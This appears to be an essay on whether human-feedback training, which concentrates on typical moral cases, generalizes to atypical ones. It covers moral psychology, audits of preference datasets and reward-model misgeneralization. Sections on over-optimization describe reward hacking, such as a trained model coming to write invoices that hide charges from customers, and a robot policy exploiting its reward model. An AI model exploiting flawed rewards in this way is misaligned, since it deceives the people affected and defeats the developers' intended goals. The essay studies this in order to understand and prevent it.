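However, that reply leaves the theory with a different problem. In the second study, people rated the impure acts 55 for harmfulness on average and the harmful acts 68, but showed no detectable difference in how wrong they judged the two kinds of act. The third study found the same pattern, with harmfulness averages of 43 and 58. If wrongness depended only on perceived harm, the impure acts should have seemed less wrong. Proponents can appeal to the theory's other two ingredients, broken norms and negative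 feeling, but then harm explains less of the judgment.

Rottman and Young did not match the acts for weirdness, so weirdness could still have made people insensitive to dose. Boots (2025) tested this in a master's project, *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, by adding harmful acts that were as weird as the impure ones. In one, a man throws a microwave at a cow. In another, a person captures either one hungry bear or 20 from a bicycle-riding circus act and releases them inside an elementary school. The 314 participants rated ordinary harms at 68 on average for a low dose and 80 for a high one. Ratings rose from 73 to 82 for weird harms, but only from 73 to 75 for impure acts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

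So weirdness does not explain most of the insensitivity to dose. It may explain a little, because the increase was slightly smaller for weird harms than for ordinary ones. The result also distinguishes bizarre acts from acts that fit the dyad poorly. Throwing a microwave at a cow is bizarre, but it fits the dyad well because it has an agent, a victim and an obvious injury. People judged such acts much as they judged ordinary harms.

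Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, reviewed 30 years of research and found about nine meanings of "purity", from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. They argue that impure acts are united by the absence of obvious harm to another person. If they are right, Rottman and Young may have found out how people judge acts without a clear victim, rather than how a special sense of purity works. People would condemn such acts about as firmly as ordinary harms, but their judgments would depend less on how much of the wrong was done.

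### A template or a definition?

McHugh and colleagues object that proponents of the theory call the dyad a prototype but treat it as a definition. If it is a prototype, some acts that harm nobody should still count as wrong because of their other features. But proponents use harm to distinguish immoral acts from merely unconventional ones, and when someone gives an example of a harmless wrong, they reply that people perceive harm in it. This makes perceived harm a necessary condition, as in the classical view of concepts. Proponents allow for exceptions, but expect them to be rare and unstable.

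Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto made a related complaint on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They accept dyadic completion and agree that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in Western cultures. But they accuse Gray and his colleagues of claiming that all morality comes down to harm, then testing only the weaker claim that harm is more important or comes to mind more easily than other concerns. They also criticize experiments from 2015 that found few differences between liberals and conservatives, because the samples had only 79 to 111 people and the researchers counted political moderates as conservatives. In their view, Gray and his colleagues also attack a caricature of moral foundations theory in which the five concerns work in complete isolation.

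Landy distinguishes the features people associate with a category from the process they use to decide whether something belongs to it. People may associate wrongdoing with harm without checking for harm each time they judge an act. The lists headed by murder and abuse are evidence about association, while the experiments with gishing and contagion are evidence about the process, at least for the acts they tested.

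Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admire the simplicity of the dyad but doubt that it can account for all the findings on moral judgment. Recklessness is an obvious difficulty, because people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely even though he intended no harm and has no victim. Defenders of the theory answer that people imagine the crash that could have happened. They probably do, but if imagined harm counts, it is hard to think of a condemned act that would contradict the theory.

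The strong claim is therefore doubtful, but the weak one has good support and is enough to suggest where people might misjudge atypical cases.

### Five ways to depart from the dyad

Cutting a neighbour's brake lines to kill him fits the template closely. We can remove one part of the dyad at a time while keeping the damage just as serious. If people then condemn the act less only because it fits the template less well, they are judging it wrongly. But some of these changes may be morally relevant in themselves, so milder condemnation is not always clearly a mistake.

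**Harm by omission.** A mechanic notices that a customer's brakes are failing and says nothing. The truthful advertisement about the inspection in May is similar because the seller's omission endangers the buyer. The theory implies that harmful silence will be condemned less than harmful action because it is a less obvious cause, and experiments on people support this. In research by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, people thought it worse to poison an opponent by recommending a salad containing peanuts than to keep quiet while he ordered it. It is disputed whether they were wrong, since many philosophers also hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

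**Harm spread over many people.** A garage that overcharges 100,000 customers by a dollar each takes as much money as one that cheats a single customer out of $100,000, but none of its customers looks like a victim. The evidence on how people judge such cases is indirect. Pratt and colleagues found that people agreed more strongly that poor health harms society than that it harms particular other people (averages of 5.3 and 4.6 on a seven-point scale). Yet in a further sample of 700, only perceived harm to particular others predicted how far people saw health as a moral issue (a standardized coefficient of 0.50, against 0.05 for harm to society). Perceived harm to society also did not predict moral concern about any of eight specific issues, including smoking and flu shots. These are correlations, and the questions about society mostly concerned its economy and strength, so applying the results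 to many tiny losses is an inference.

Some harms have no identifiable culprit. Suppose a car's brakes fail because four suppliers each trimmed a safety margin, none by enough to cause a crash alone. The theory of dyadic morality allows two predictions: people might condemn what happened less because they see no agent, or dyadic completion might lead them to find one. There is some evidence for the first. Paharia and colleagues found that people condemned a drug company less for a price increase if it sold the drug to an intermediary who raised the price. But the intermediary is still someone to blame, so the experiment does not test a case like the four suppliers. There is also some evidence for the second, since people who suffer misfortunes often blame God, and medieval Europeans put pigs on trial. How people would judge the suppliers can only be inferred, and the theory does not settle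 which prediction is right.

**Statistical and future victims.** A carmaker switches to a cheaper part, knowing that it will cause about three extra deaths a year among a million drivers. Nobody can say who will die. Pratt and colleagues told 282 people about someone who starts or stops taking a sleep aid, then presented the choice as one that causes or prevents 2,000 traffic deaths a year. Linking the choice to these deaths made people treat it more as a moral issue. But no version of the story named an individual victim, so the experiment cannot show whether statistical victims count for less than named ones. It also cannot show whether people not yet born count for less. The theory allows people to see future generations as victims, but it is only an inference that they will find this harder than seeing a crying child as a victim.

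**Victims whose minds are hard to perceive.** One example is the crayfish killed when a driver empties old brake fluid into a stream. In the survey of minds, people gave fewer rights to creatures they saw as having less experience. That is a correlation, but people's perception of a mind can also change with their own interests. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had to eat beef jerky later saw less of a mind in cows than those who had to eat cashews. Any resulting change in their concern for cows would not reflect what cows can feel.

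Human victims can have a similar problem. In seven studies, Gray and Wegner (2009) found that people see those who do good or evil as less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them. Participants were willing to inflict more pain on someone who had done good than on someone who had done nothing. If this effect extends to the car with the failing brakes, people may mind the misleading advertisement less when the buyer is a heroic firefighter than when he is an ordinary clerk, though both are equally likely to crash.

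## Does the feedback data concentrate on typical cases?

Human feedback can fail to prepare a model for atypical moral cases because raters judge those cases badly or because nobody asks raters about them. Premise 2, that feedback data concentrate on typical cases, concerns the second problem. The ideal test would be to draw a random sample of comparisons, have people rate how typical each moral situation is, and count the typical and atypical ones. The published audits instead counted topics, values or differences between answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about the premise.

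### Where the comparisons come from

For the HH-RLHF dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. They asked for help in one part of the data and tried to provoke harmful answers in the other. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, all in English, with one annotator per prompt. Its moral situations are therefore largely the ones those 115 people thought to type. Crowdworkers asked to think up something harmful may well start with murder and theft, as Schein and Gray's participants did.

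Other developers got their prompts and judges from other sources. The table covers the six public datasets that Liu and colleagues searched for examples of values. They kept only English text and one pair of answers per prompt. The last two columns give the number of pairs they examined and the share in which one answer clearly served at least one value better than the other did.

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Who judged the answers | Pairs | Relevant to a value |
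|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Partly a fixed list, partly the annotators | People in five countries | 126,688 | 82% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Requests that invite harmful answers | Annotators, who judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately | 73,907 | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Existing collections of instructions and questions | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 93% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | 42,537 | 86% |
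| WildFeedback | Real conversations with a chatbot | Users, through their later reactions | 20,181 | 94% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly real conversations that users shared | Three to five people per pair | 10,162 | 90% |

Community Alignment is the broadest of these. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built it with 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of its 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English. With more annotators, the data should cover more kinds of situations, but much of it still concerns everyday requests such as travel advice.

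### What the audits counted

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) read 6,501 items from HH-RLHF and assigned each to one of seven groups of values. They labelled 2,403 items as seeking practical information and 1,999 as seeking knowledge, together 68% of the sample. Only 386 items were about well-being and peace, and 203 were about justice and the rights of people and animals. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on whole datasets. It assigned 1.76% of HH-RLHF to justice and rights, and 0.04% (about eight of 19,578 items) of WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset of answers to factual questions. In a check of 500 classifications, 84% were correct, so a figure as small as 0.04% may be mostly error.

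These are in effect counts of topics. The answers that people chose and the ones they rejected had almost the same mix of labels, so we can learn little from the labels about which values people preferred. Each item also got only one label, so a question about the flu vaccine counts as seeking information even if the two answers differ in honesty.

The examples that Obi and colleagues quote from the smaller groups are more informative. One user wants to rob his dentist after work, another wants to buy a slave, and a third can't see why he may hit his PlayStation but not his dog. The first two are very typical wrongs. If the rest of the 203 items on justice and rights are similar, the moral part of HH-RLHF is small and consists mainly of typical cases. But the quoted examples may be more typical than the rest, because researchers, like other people, usually illustrate a category with its typical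 members.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied how the answers in a pair differ, because a model can learn a preference only about something that varies between them. They trained a small network on each of seven datasets to find common differences, then checked which ones predicted people's choices. In HH-RLHF, 9% of pairs differed in whether the answer engaged with a violent or illegal request or refused it, and engaging lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, refusing lowered the chance by 31 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets may be training on contradictory signals about when to refuse. But each network had only 32 features, so it would probably miss an important but rare difference, such as whether an answer leaves out a mechanic's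 warning.

Even a well-chosen prompt can be of little use if the candidate answers are too similar. Suppose a seller asks for the advertisement about the inspection in May, and the model writes it as requested in both answers. The rater can then only pick the better-written one, and the model learns nothing about honesty from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with another kind of value. For each of a set of everyday prompts, they sampled four answers independently from the same model, as developers usually do. On average across models, only 15% of these sets of four included an answer that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. When they asked a model to write four answers that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Traditional values are not an atypical moral case, but independent sampling could just as easily leave out the one answer in which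 the model notices the warning.

### Forty-nine values out of 66

The count by Liu and colleagues comes closest to measuring coverage. They labelled the data with a language model and found 275,377 pairs relevant to at least one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They used each pair for at most one value, and 49 of the 66 values reached 4,000 pairs.

Liu and colleagues had more than the 264,000 pairs needed for full sets for all 66 values, so the shortage came from an uneven spread, with many pairs for some values and too few for others. The number 49 also depends partly on their choice of 4,000 pairs per set, a compromise between the size of each set and the number of values. Smaller sets would have let them include more values.

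The high share of relevant pairs doesn't mean that the datasets are full of moral questions, because the 66 values include leaving out filler, fixing only the code that the user asked about, and not asking needless clarifying questions. Before counting, Liu and colleagues removed values that a model can only show over a long interaction or when using tools, and those for which a model would refuse to write a violating response, such as not endangering humanity. The count therefore left out some of the rarest and most serious situations.

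One of the 66 values is giving accurate overall impressions rather than answers that are technically true but misleading. The advertisement about the inspection in May is wrong because it violates this value. Liu and colleagues illustrate how they labelled data for this value with two answers to the question "Who is music artist, Darwin or Shakespeare?" A value could have 4,000 examples like that and none in which anyone might get hurt. So enough data about a value does not guarantee any data about its atypical cases.

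### How clear cases get through

Developers often choose prompts that users commonly send, because they want the model to be good at what people ask for. The resulting data favours common situations, which aren't necessarily typical, and contains few rare ones. If one request in 50,000 involved a truthful advertisement that hides a danger, a random sample as large as HH-RLHF would contain about three such requests. Routine prompts may also yield poor labels. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators often have no real preference about greetings and plain factual exchanges, and rate them only because the task requires it.

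A second filter removes comparisons on which annotators disagree. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual judgments, including those for the missing pairs, which raises the number of pairs from about 10,000 to about 12,000. It also examines MultiPref, in which four people judged each of 10,000 pairs. Annotators preferred different answers in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where they had at most slight preferences.

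If people disagree most about items of middling typicality, as they did about bookends, this filter should remove a larger share of atypical moral cases than of typical ones. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and annotators split between an answer that lists some and one that says there are none. However, most disagreement in these datasets has little to do with morality, so most of what a filter for agreement removes will too. In a hand-checked sample, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while the choice between complying and refusing played a part in only 5% and 4%. MultiPref annotators also disagreed about safety (16%) and about which of two refusals was better (20%).

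Even when developers keep disputed pairs, they lose the record of disagreement if they reduce each pair to a majority vote. Suppose three of five raters prefer answer A. A reward model trained on all five judgments fits them best by scoring A 0.41 higher, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 60% chance that a person prefers A. A model trained only on the majority's choice gets the same data as if all five had preferred A. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored the answers in disputed pairs almost as far apart as those in agreed pairs. One of their models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, predicted ratings on a five-point scale. Its average gap between the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

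Training on every individual judgment did not fix this in the standard models. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. Even then, the labels may not show how unsure each rater was. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that people who are required to choose will do so even when they have no view, and recommends an "unsure" option. It adds that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters tend to base their judgment on whichever aspect stands out. In the advertisement about the inspection, that could easily be that every sentence is true.

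Researchers who build moral datasets often deliberately select clear cases. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did so for ETHICS, a 2020 benchmark that tests whether a model's moral judgments match people's. For its section on everyday morality, they asked contributors to write pairs of short scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which she does not. Other people then labelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded any that received conflicting labels. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and kept only posts on which nearly all voters agreed.

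This filtering is a sensible way to get the reliable answers a benchmark needs for scoring. But it also removes most of the cases that would reveal whether a model judges by resemblance. If developers filter their training data and tests in the same way, a model can do well on both while its handling of the excluded cases remains unknown.

### Familiar wording is something else

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators tend to prefer familiar text, and calls this "typicality bias". The term refers to familiar wording, not to how typical a moral case is. An answer about a bizarre dilemma can still be written in stock phrases.

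To measure the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which people had rated both answers as equally correct. They measured each answer's familiarity by its probability under a base model. As an answer's familiarity relative to the other answer in its pair rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model.

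*Verbalized Sampling* goes on to model what this does to training. If a score equals an answer's real quality plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability, then the exact solution for the trained model becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × e^(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here q(y) is the real quality of answer y. As before, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the drift penalty. With no bias, γ is 1 and the formula is the usual one. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting model writes the more familiar one 75% of the time. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the trained model writes the more familiar answer 90% of the time.

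Some of this preference may be reasonable. The pairs had equal ratings for correctness but could still differ in clarity, and awkward writing is both improbable and unhelpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. It also cites evidence that models acting as judges prefer text they can easily predict, so replacing human raters with models would not remove the bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives a competing explanation for why trained models become more uniform. It attributes the change to the drift penalty itself, which it says makes models give too much weight to majority opinions.

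Familiar wording could still affect atypical cases indirectly. Raters might prefer a stock reply about honesty in advertising to an awkward but more accurate one about what the mechanic said. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the HelpSteer result is not evidence that raters prefer familiar moral verdicts.

### Unusual cases on purpose

Developers know that ordinary prompts miss some problems, so they also collect prompts that invite harm. Part of HH-RLHF and all of PKU-SafeRLHF come from such prompts, but these are not always morally atypical. Hiding a request for poison inside a poem is unusual, for example, but poisoning someone is a typical wrong. Harmless requests that look harmful are a better test of whether a model relies on resemblance. Tülu 3, an open collection of training data, includes some of these from the WildJailbreak dataset, which supplies about 5% of Tülu 3's examples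 of prompts with model answers.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, go further and describe many HH-RLHF comparisons as nuanced or edge cases. They did not count these cases, but they found raters' choices hard to predict. Ten language models that they trained as reward models scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is some evidence that the comparisons are not clear-cut. However, a comparison can be close even in a typical situation. For example, raters may struggle to choose between two refusals to write that the brakes are new, one curt and one kind.

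Synthetic data can fill gaps more directly. For each of their 66 values, Liu and colleagues used a model to generate 100 areas of conversation and prompts within them, then collected 5,000 example answers that followed the value. The 17 values that had too few examples in public preference data got as many as the rest. But a model inventing situations may also start with typical ones, and it may refuse to write the worst. When Liu and colleagues generated test scenarios, refusals and similar errors made 1,240 of the prompts unusable. They fixed 952 by trying again and dropped the others.

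Preference data are also a small part of a model's training data. Base models learn from text that includes much of what novelists, judges and advice columnists have written about strange dilemmas, so the feedback data's concentration on typical cases may matter less.

For the public datasets, premise 2 is plausible, since moral topics are scarce and several common practices favour clear cases. It is much harder to say how far it holds for the models most people use. Obi and colleagues found that people had downloaded HH-RLHF at least 109,200 times and used it to train more than 156 models, but the leading laboratories now rely mainly on data they do not publish. Outsiders cannot see which prompts these laboratories give their raters, how many disputed comparisons they discard, or how many rare situations they add. The private data could be much better than the public data, because a laboratory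 can collect cases that its own model got wrong. The private data could also be narrower, if the laboratory filters harder for agreement. Outsiders can test the finished model on atypical cases, but a bad result would not show whether those cases were missing from the training data or mislabelled.

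## Why might training on typical cases fail on atypical ones?

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is later used on. Many shifts are harmless. A spam filter trained on emails about fake watches may work just as well on emails about fake handbags. A shift causes errors when the model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training cases but not in the new ones.

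In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways that training on typical cases can fail on atypical ones. First, the training data sometimes favor the wrong rule. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the labels, so any network that fitted those images as well as possible would have used it.

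In other cases, the data fit several rules equally well, and training settles on one of them for arbitrary reasons, such as the random numbers it starts from. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and philosophers call a similar problem underdetermination. Copies of the model that do equally well on held-out cases (cases from the same source that training did not use) can then behave very differently after a shift. If the data instead reward the wrong rule, every copy should make the same mistake.

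### Two rules that nearly always agree

Suppose a reward model could learn either of two rules. Rule A marks down answers that help someone directly harm a visible victim. Rule B, the one people want, marks down answers that help someone set back another person's interests without justification.

Both rules favour refusing to explain how to cut a neighbour's brake lines. They give different results when a garage manager asks for invoices that hide an extra dollar from each of 100,000 customers. There is no visible victim, so rule A favours the more helpful answer, while rule B favours refusing. Rule A can also be the stricter one. A nurse who asks how to hold a frightened child still for an injection will hurt a visible victim, but for a good reason, so only rule A penalises the advice.

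Suppose the rules disagree on 1% of pairs of answers, and that annotators choose the answer that rule B favours 75% of the time. A developer tests both rules on 2,000 held-out pairs. On the 1,980 pairs where the rules agree, each matches the annotators 1,485 times. On the other 20, rule B matches them 15 times and rule A five times. In total, rule B matches the annotators on 1,500 pairs (75.0%) and rule A on 1,490 (74.5%).

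The difference between the rules is hard to see in their overall scores. If the developer had tested each rule on a separate sample of 2,000 pairs, chance could easily have produced a half-point gap, since each score has a standard error of about one point. But on the 20 disputed pairs, rule B scores 75% and rule A scores 25%. Even with so few pairs, rule B would come out ahead about 99% of the time. To know which pairs to look at, though, the developer has to suspect that the model might have learned something like rule A.

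D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for this purpose. A developer can score groups of cases separately, test on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, or change one feature of a case and see whether the output changes as it should. For example, she could compare the invoices that take a dollar from each of 100,000 customers with an invoice that takes $100,000 from one.

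Reward models can be about equally accurate on held-out data and still prefer different answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, using the same data but different random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. Their mid-sized models for judging helpfulness agreed with annotators on an average of 68.5% of held-out pairs of answers, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

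Two judges could disagree harmlessly if several answers were about equally good. But when one reward model chose an answer, models with a different pretraining seed also scored that answer significantly lower than the first model did. The largest of these models had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the tasks were not moral. Current models may therefore disagree more or less about moral cases.

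### Rarity alone is not enough

So far, the example only shows that a test can miss the difference between the rules. Training might still find it. Suppose each rule gives a probability of 75% to the answer it favours. Whenever an annotator sides with rule B on a disputed pair, the odds of rule B over rule A triple, and whenever she sides with rule A, they fall to a third. Statisticians often measure such evidence in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. A factor of three is 1.10 nats, so the average evidence from a disputed pair is

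0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.55 nats in favour of rule B.

A dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain about 100 disputed ones, and a dataset as large as HH-RLHF would contain about 1,700. The 100 disputed pairs would favour rule B by about 55 nats, or odds of more than 10²³ to 1. Five disputed pairs would favour it by under 3 nats, or odds of about 16 to 1, and in roughly one in ten such sets of five, most annotators would happen to side with rule A. Adding a million typical pairs would not change any of these figures, because the two rules make the same predictions about typical pairs.

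A good learner can therefore handle rare cases if the dataset is large enough to contain a fair number of them, but three things other than rarity can still make it fail.

One reason is that the dataset may contain no pairs of responses that two possible rules would rank differently. In that case, it provides no evidence for one rule over the other, and the learner keeps whichever it favoured at the start.

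Biased labels are worse. If annotators side with rule B on only 40% of disputed pairs, each pair favours rule A by 0.22 nats on average and 100 pairs favour it by 22, so collecting more labels makes the learner more confident in the wrong rule. This could happen with the invoices if annotators, like the people in Pratt and colleagues' study, care less about harm to society than about harm to particular people.

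The learner may also start with a strong bias toward the simpler rule. If its initial odds are 1,000 to 1 (6.9 nats) in favour of rule A, five disputed pairs will not usually be enough to overcome them, because that takes about 13 pairs on average.

Training lowers a neural network's average penalty rather than literally choosing between two rules. Replacing rule A with rule B would lower that average only from 0.568 to 0.562, and a training run that stops early might never make such a small improvement. The network can also reduce the penalty by keeping rule A and learning exceptions for the disputed cases in its data. For example, it might learn to refuse requests for dishonest invoices but still help a carmaker hide a small risk spread over a million drivers. The 55 nats that count against rule A alone don't count against rule A with the right exceptions.

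### How optimization makes small errors matter

A reward model's mistakes about rare answers may do little harm while it only ranks answers that people wrote or chose, but they matter more when a language model is trained to maximize its scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that a reward model can be accurate on average and still cause large losses, because optimization can concentrate on answers where its errors are large. Optimization also changes which answers the language model writes, and some of the new ones may have been rare or absent in the preference data.

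The exact solution for the trained model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 1% of the time the starting model responds to the garage manager by writing invoices that hide the extra dollar, and that it otherwise declines. Annotators would hardly ever have seen these dishonest invoices, and the reward model mistakenly scores them 3 points higher than declining. After training, the model writes them 17% of the time at β = 1 and 80% of the time at β = 0.5.

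This problem is called reward over-optimization. In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied it by using a fixed reward model in place of human raters and training other reward models on its labels. As they optimized a language model's answers harder against the trained models, the fixed model's scores for those answers rose at first, then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the average improvement in true quality is at most

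σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and M is the number of comparisons. The remaining term, p, is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model helps until K reaches the logarithm. Beyond that, the data can't support any more improvement, and the model risks exploiting mistakes in the scores.

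Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. As predicted, the best achievable improvement grew slowly, roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only 40%.

Their model uses one value of p for every prompt. Allowing p to be smaller for atypical prompts suggests why these are at particular risk. If 1% of 300,000 comparisons bear on a typical prompt, the data support a K of about 8.7. If only one in 50,000 bears on an atypical prompt, the data support a K of about 2.6. Developers normally use a single drift penalty for all prompts, so an amount of training that suits typical prompts could be too much for atypical ones.

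Good benchmark scores do not rule out such failures. The best reward models match annotators' choices on 94% of the pairs in one well-known benchmark and 84% in its successor. But according to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and language models can learn to exploit those differences. Benchmark accuracy may also be misleading if the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those the language model writes during training, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

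*CriticHack* (2026) found that a reward model for robots was good overall at telling success from failure, but had a weakness that its overall accuracy hid. Optimizing against the model could make a robot complete its task more often and also handle the wrong object more often. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen only the improvement.

Averaging several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averages were more robust than single models, especially when the models had different pretraining seeds. But when all the models rewarded the same flaw, such as formulaic answers, the average did too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models fine-tuned from the same base model, since averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones. If five reward models have all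 learned rule A, their average will still rate the dishonest invoices as acceptable.

### What happens when the test data change

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models trained on one preference dataset perform on another, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained models on each dataset's own labels, which gives a cleaner test of transfer.

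An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 agreed with 79.3% of the held-out labels in that dataset, but only 61.0% of those in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. This 18-point drop overstates the loss from transfer because the second dataset is harder to predict. Even a model trained on it reached only 72.6%. The gap between the two models on that dataset is a fairer measure of the loss, at 11.7 points (calculated before rounding). Across all the datasets and two families of models, this loss averaged 5.2 points.

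The harmlessness results are more relevant to moral cases. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy after training on each dataset's own labels. RAIL is a dataset of answers scored on several criteria for responsible AI.

| Trained on | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 64.9% | 81.2% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 92.6% | 72.5% | 90.2% |
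| RAIL | 96.5% | 70.2% | 91.1% |

The large fall from 89.3% to 64.9% in the first row may only mean that PKU-SafeRLHF was less useful as training data. The model trained on it did worst on all three tests, including the one from its own dataset, and the same was true in the other model family. Averaged over both families, the loss from transfer was about 2 points for harmlessness, compared with more than 8 for helpfulness.

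This is good evidence that a high score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a high score on another, but weak evidence about atypical moral cases, because Le and colleagues did not sort cases by typicality and the datasets differ in many other ways. For example, prompts in HelpSteer3 are more than three times as long as those in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The two sets of judges may also want different things, and a model that loses accuracy for that reason has not failed to extend anyone's values.

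### Do values have an outside test?

In principle, developers could fix the problems described so far by collecting the missing cases. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that values pose a further problem, because nothing outside them shows how they should extend to new situations.

Stuart Armstrong gave part of the argument in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his example, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It earns reward for pictures labelled as happy. The labels fit both the faces and the words, so they don't determine which of the two should count once the system can write "happy" across an unsmiling face.

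There are usually more than two candidate features. Armstrong's other example is a set of pictures that each show either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to sort the pictures correctly. Which features are worth distinguishing depends on which ones stop appearing together in later pictures.

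Later observations can often settle a factual question. If a model predicts that a set of brakes will last 60,000 miles and they fail at 40,000, the model can learn from the error. But suppose a model has concluded that an advertisement is honest whenever every sentence in it is true. If a car ad leaves out a mechanic's warning and the buyer later crashes, the crash won't prove the model wrong. It shows that the buyer was hurt, but not that leaving out the warning was dishonest.

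Armstrong argued in August 2026 that a system that only needs to predict the world can drop a concept that stops being useful, as biologists dropped the idea of a vital force. But a system that is supposed to prevent human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering when it becomes hard to apply. It has to extend the concept, and observation alone doesn't determine how. He also expects powerful systems to end up in the situations where their values are least well defined, because a search for the highest score tends to find strange cases in which the score no longer matches the intended goal.

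He told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" for a system to discover, so theory can neither guarantee success nor rule it out. One of his favourite examples of people extending their values well is the path from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. He thinks the difficulty of getting AI systems to do the same is mainly a question for experiment, and he wants developers to train for that skill directly.

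His argument is strongest for situations on which people have no settled view, and weaker for the many atypical cases that people can judge. People can tell, for example, that the advertisement about the inspection in May is misleading, so developers can test a model against their judgments. For such cases, the argument shows that nothing will automatically correct a mistaken value, but not that the value is likely to be mistaken. It also assumes that the training examples mostly determine which rule a model learns, and the main reply is that they don't.

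### The reply from pretraining

According to this reply, feedback doesn't have to teach a language model what dishonesty or suffering is, because the base model has already read so much about both. Fiction especially is full of high-stakes situations that rarely happen in life. Feedback only has to select which of the model's existing concepts should guide the assistant. A few typical examples may be enough, just as someone who speaks English needs only a few examples to work out which word a game is about.

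In the two-rule example, the learner's starting preference can therefore help. If pretraining makes rule B 20 times as likely as rule A, the reward model will follow rule B even if the feedback data contain no disputed pairs, because typical pairs don't change those odds.

Evidence suggests that what a model learns in pretraining survives feedback training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on different base models, including Llama and Gemma. The reward models differed systematically in their values, and these differences already appeared in the probabilities that the base models gave to text. The differences persisted even when the researchers trained the reward models on the same preference data with the same settings.

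This supports the claim that pretraining does much to determine which values a model learns from feedback, but it doesn't show that those values are the ones people wanted. If two base models learn different values from the same feedback, at least one must differ from what people wanted where the two disagree.

Le and colleagues provide a more direct test. To preserve what a reward model learned in pretraining, they penalized changes to its pretrained internal representations. This often helped in their experiments, but not always. When they trained a Llama model this way on HelpSteer3, with labels from a smaller model, its accuracy on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF rose from 54% to 61%. In the same test with a Qwen model, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%.

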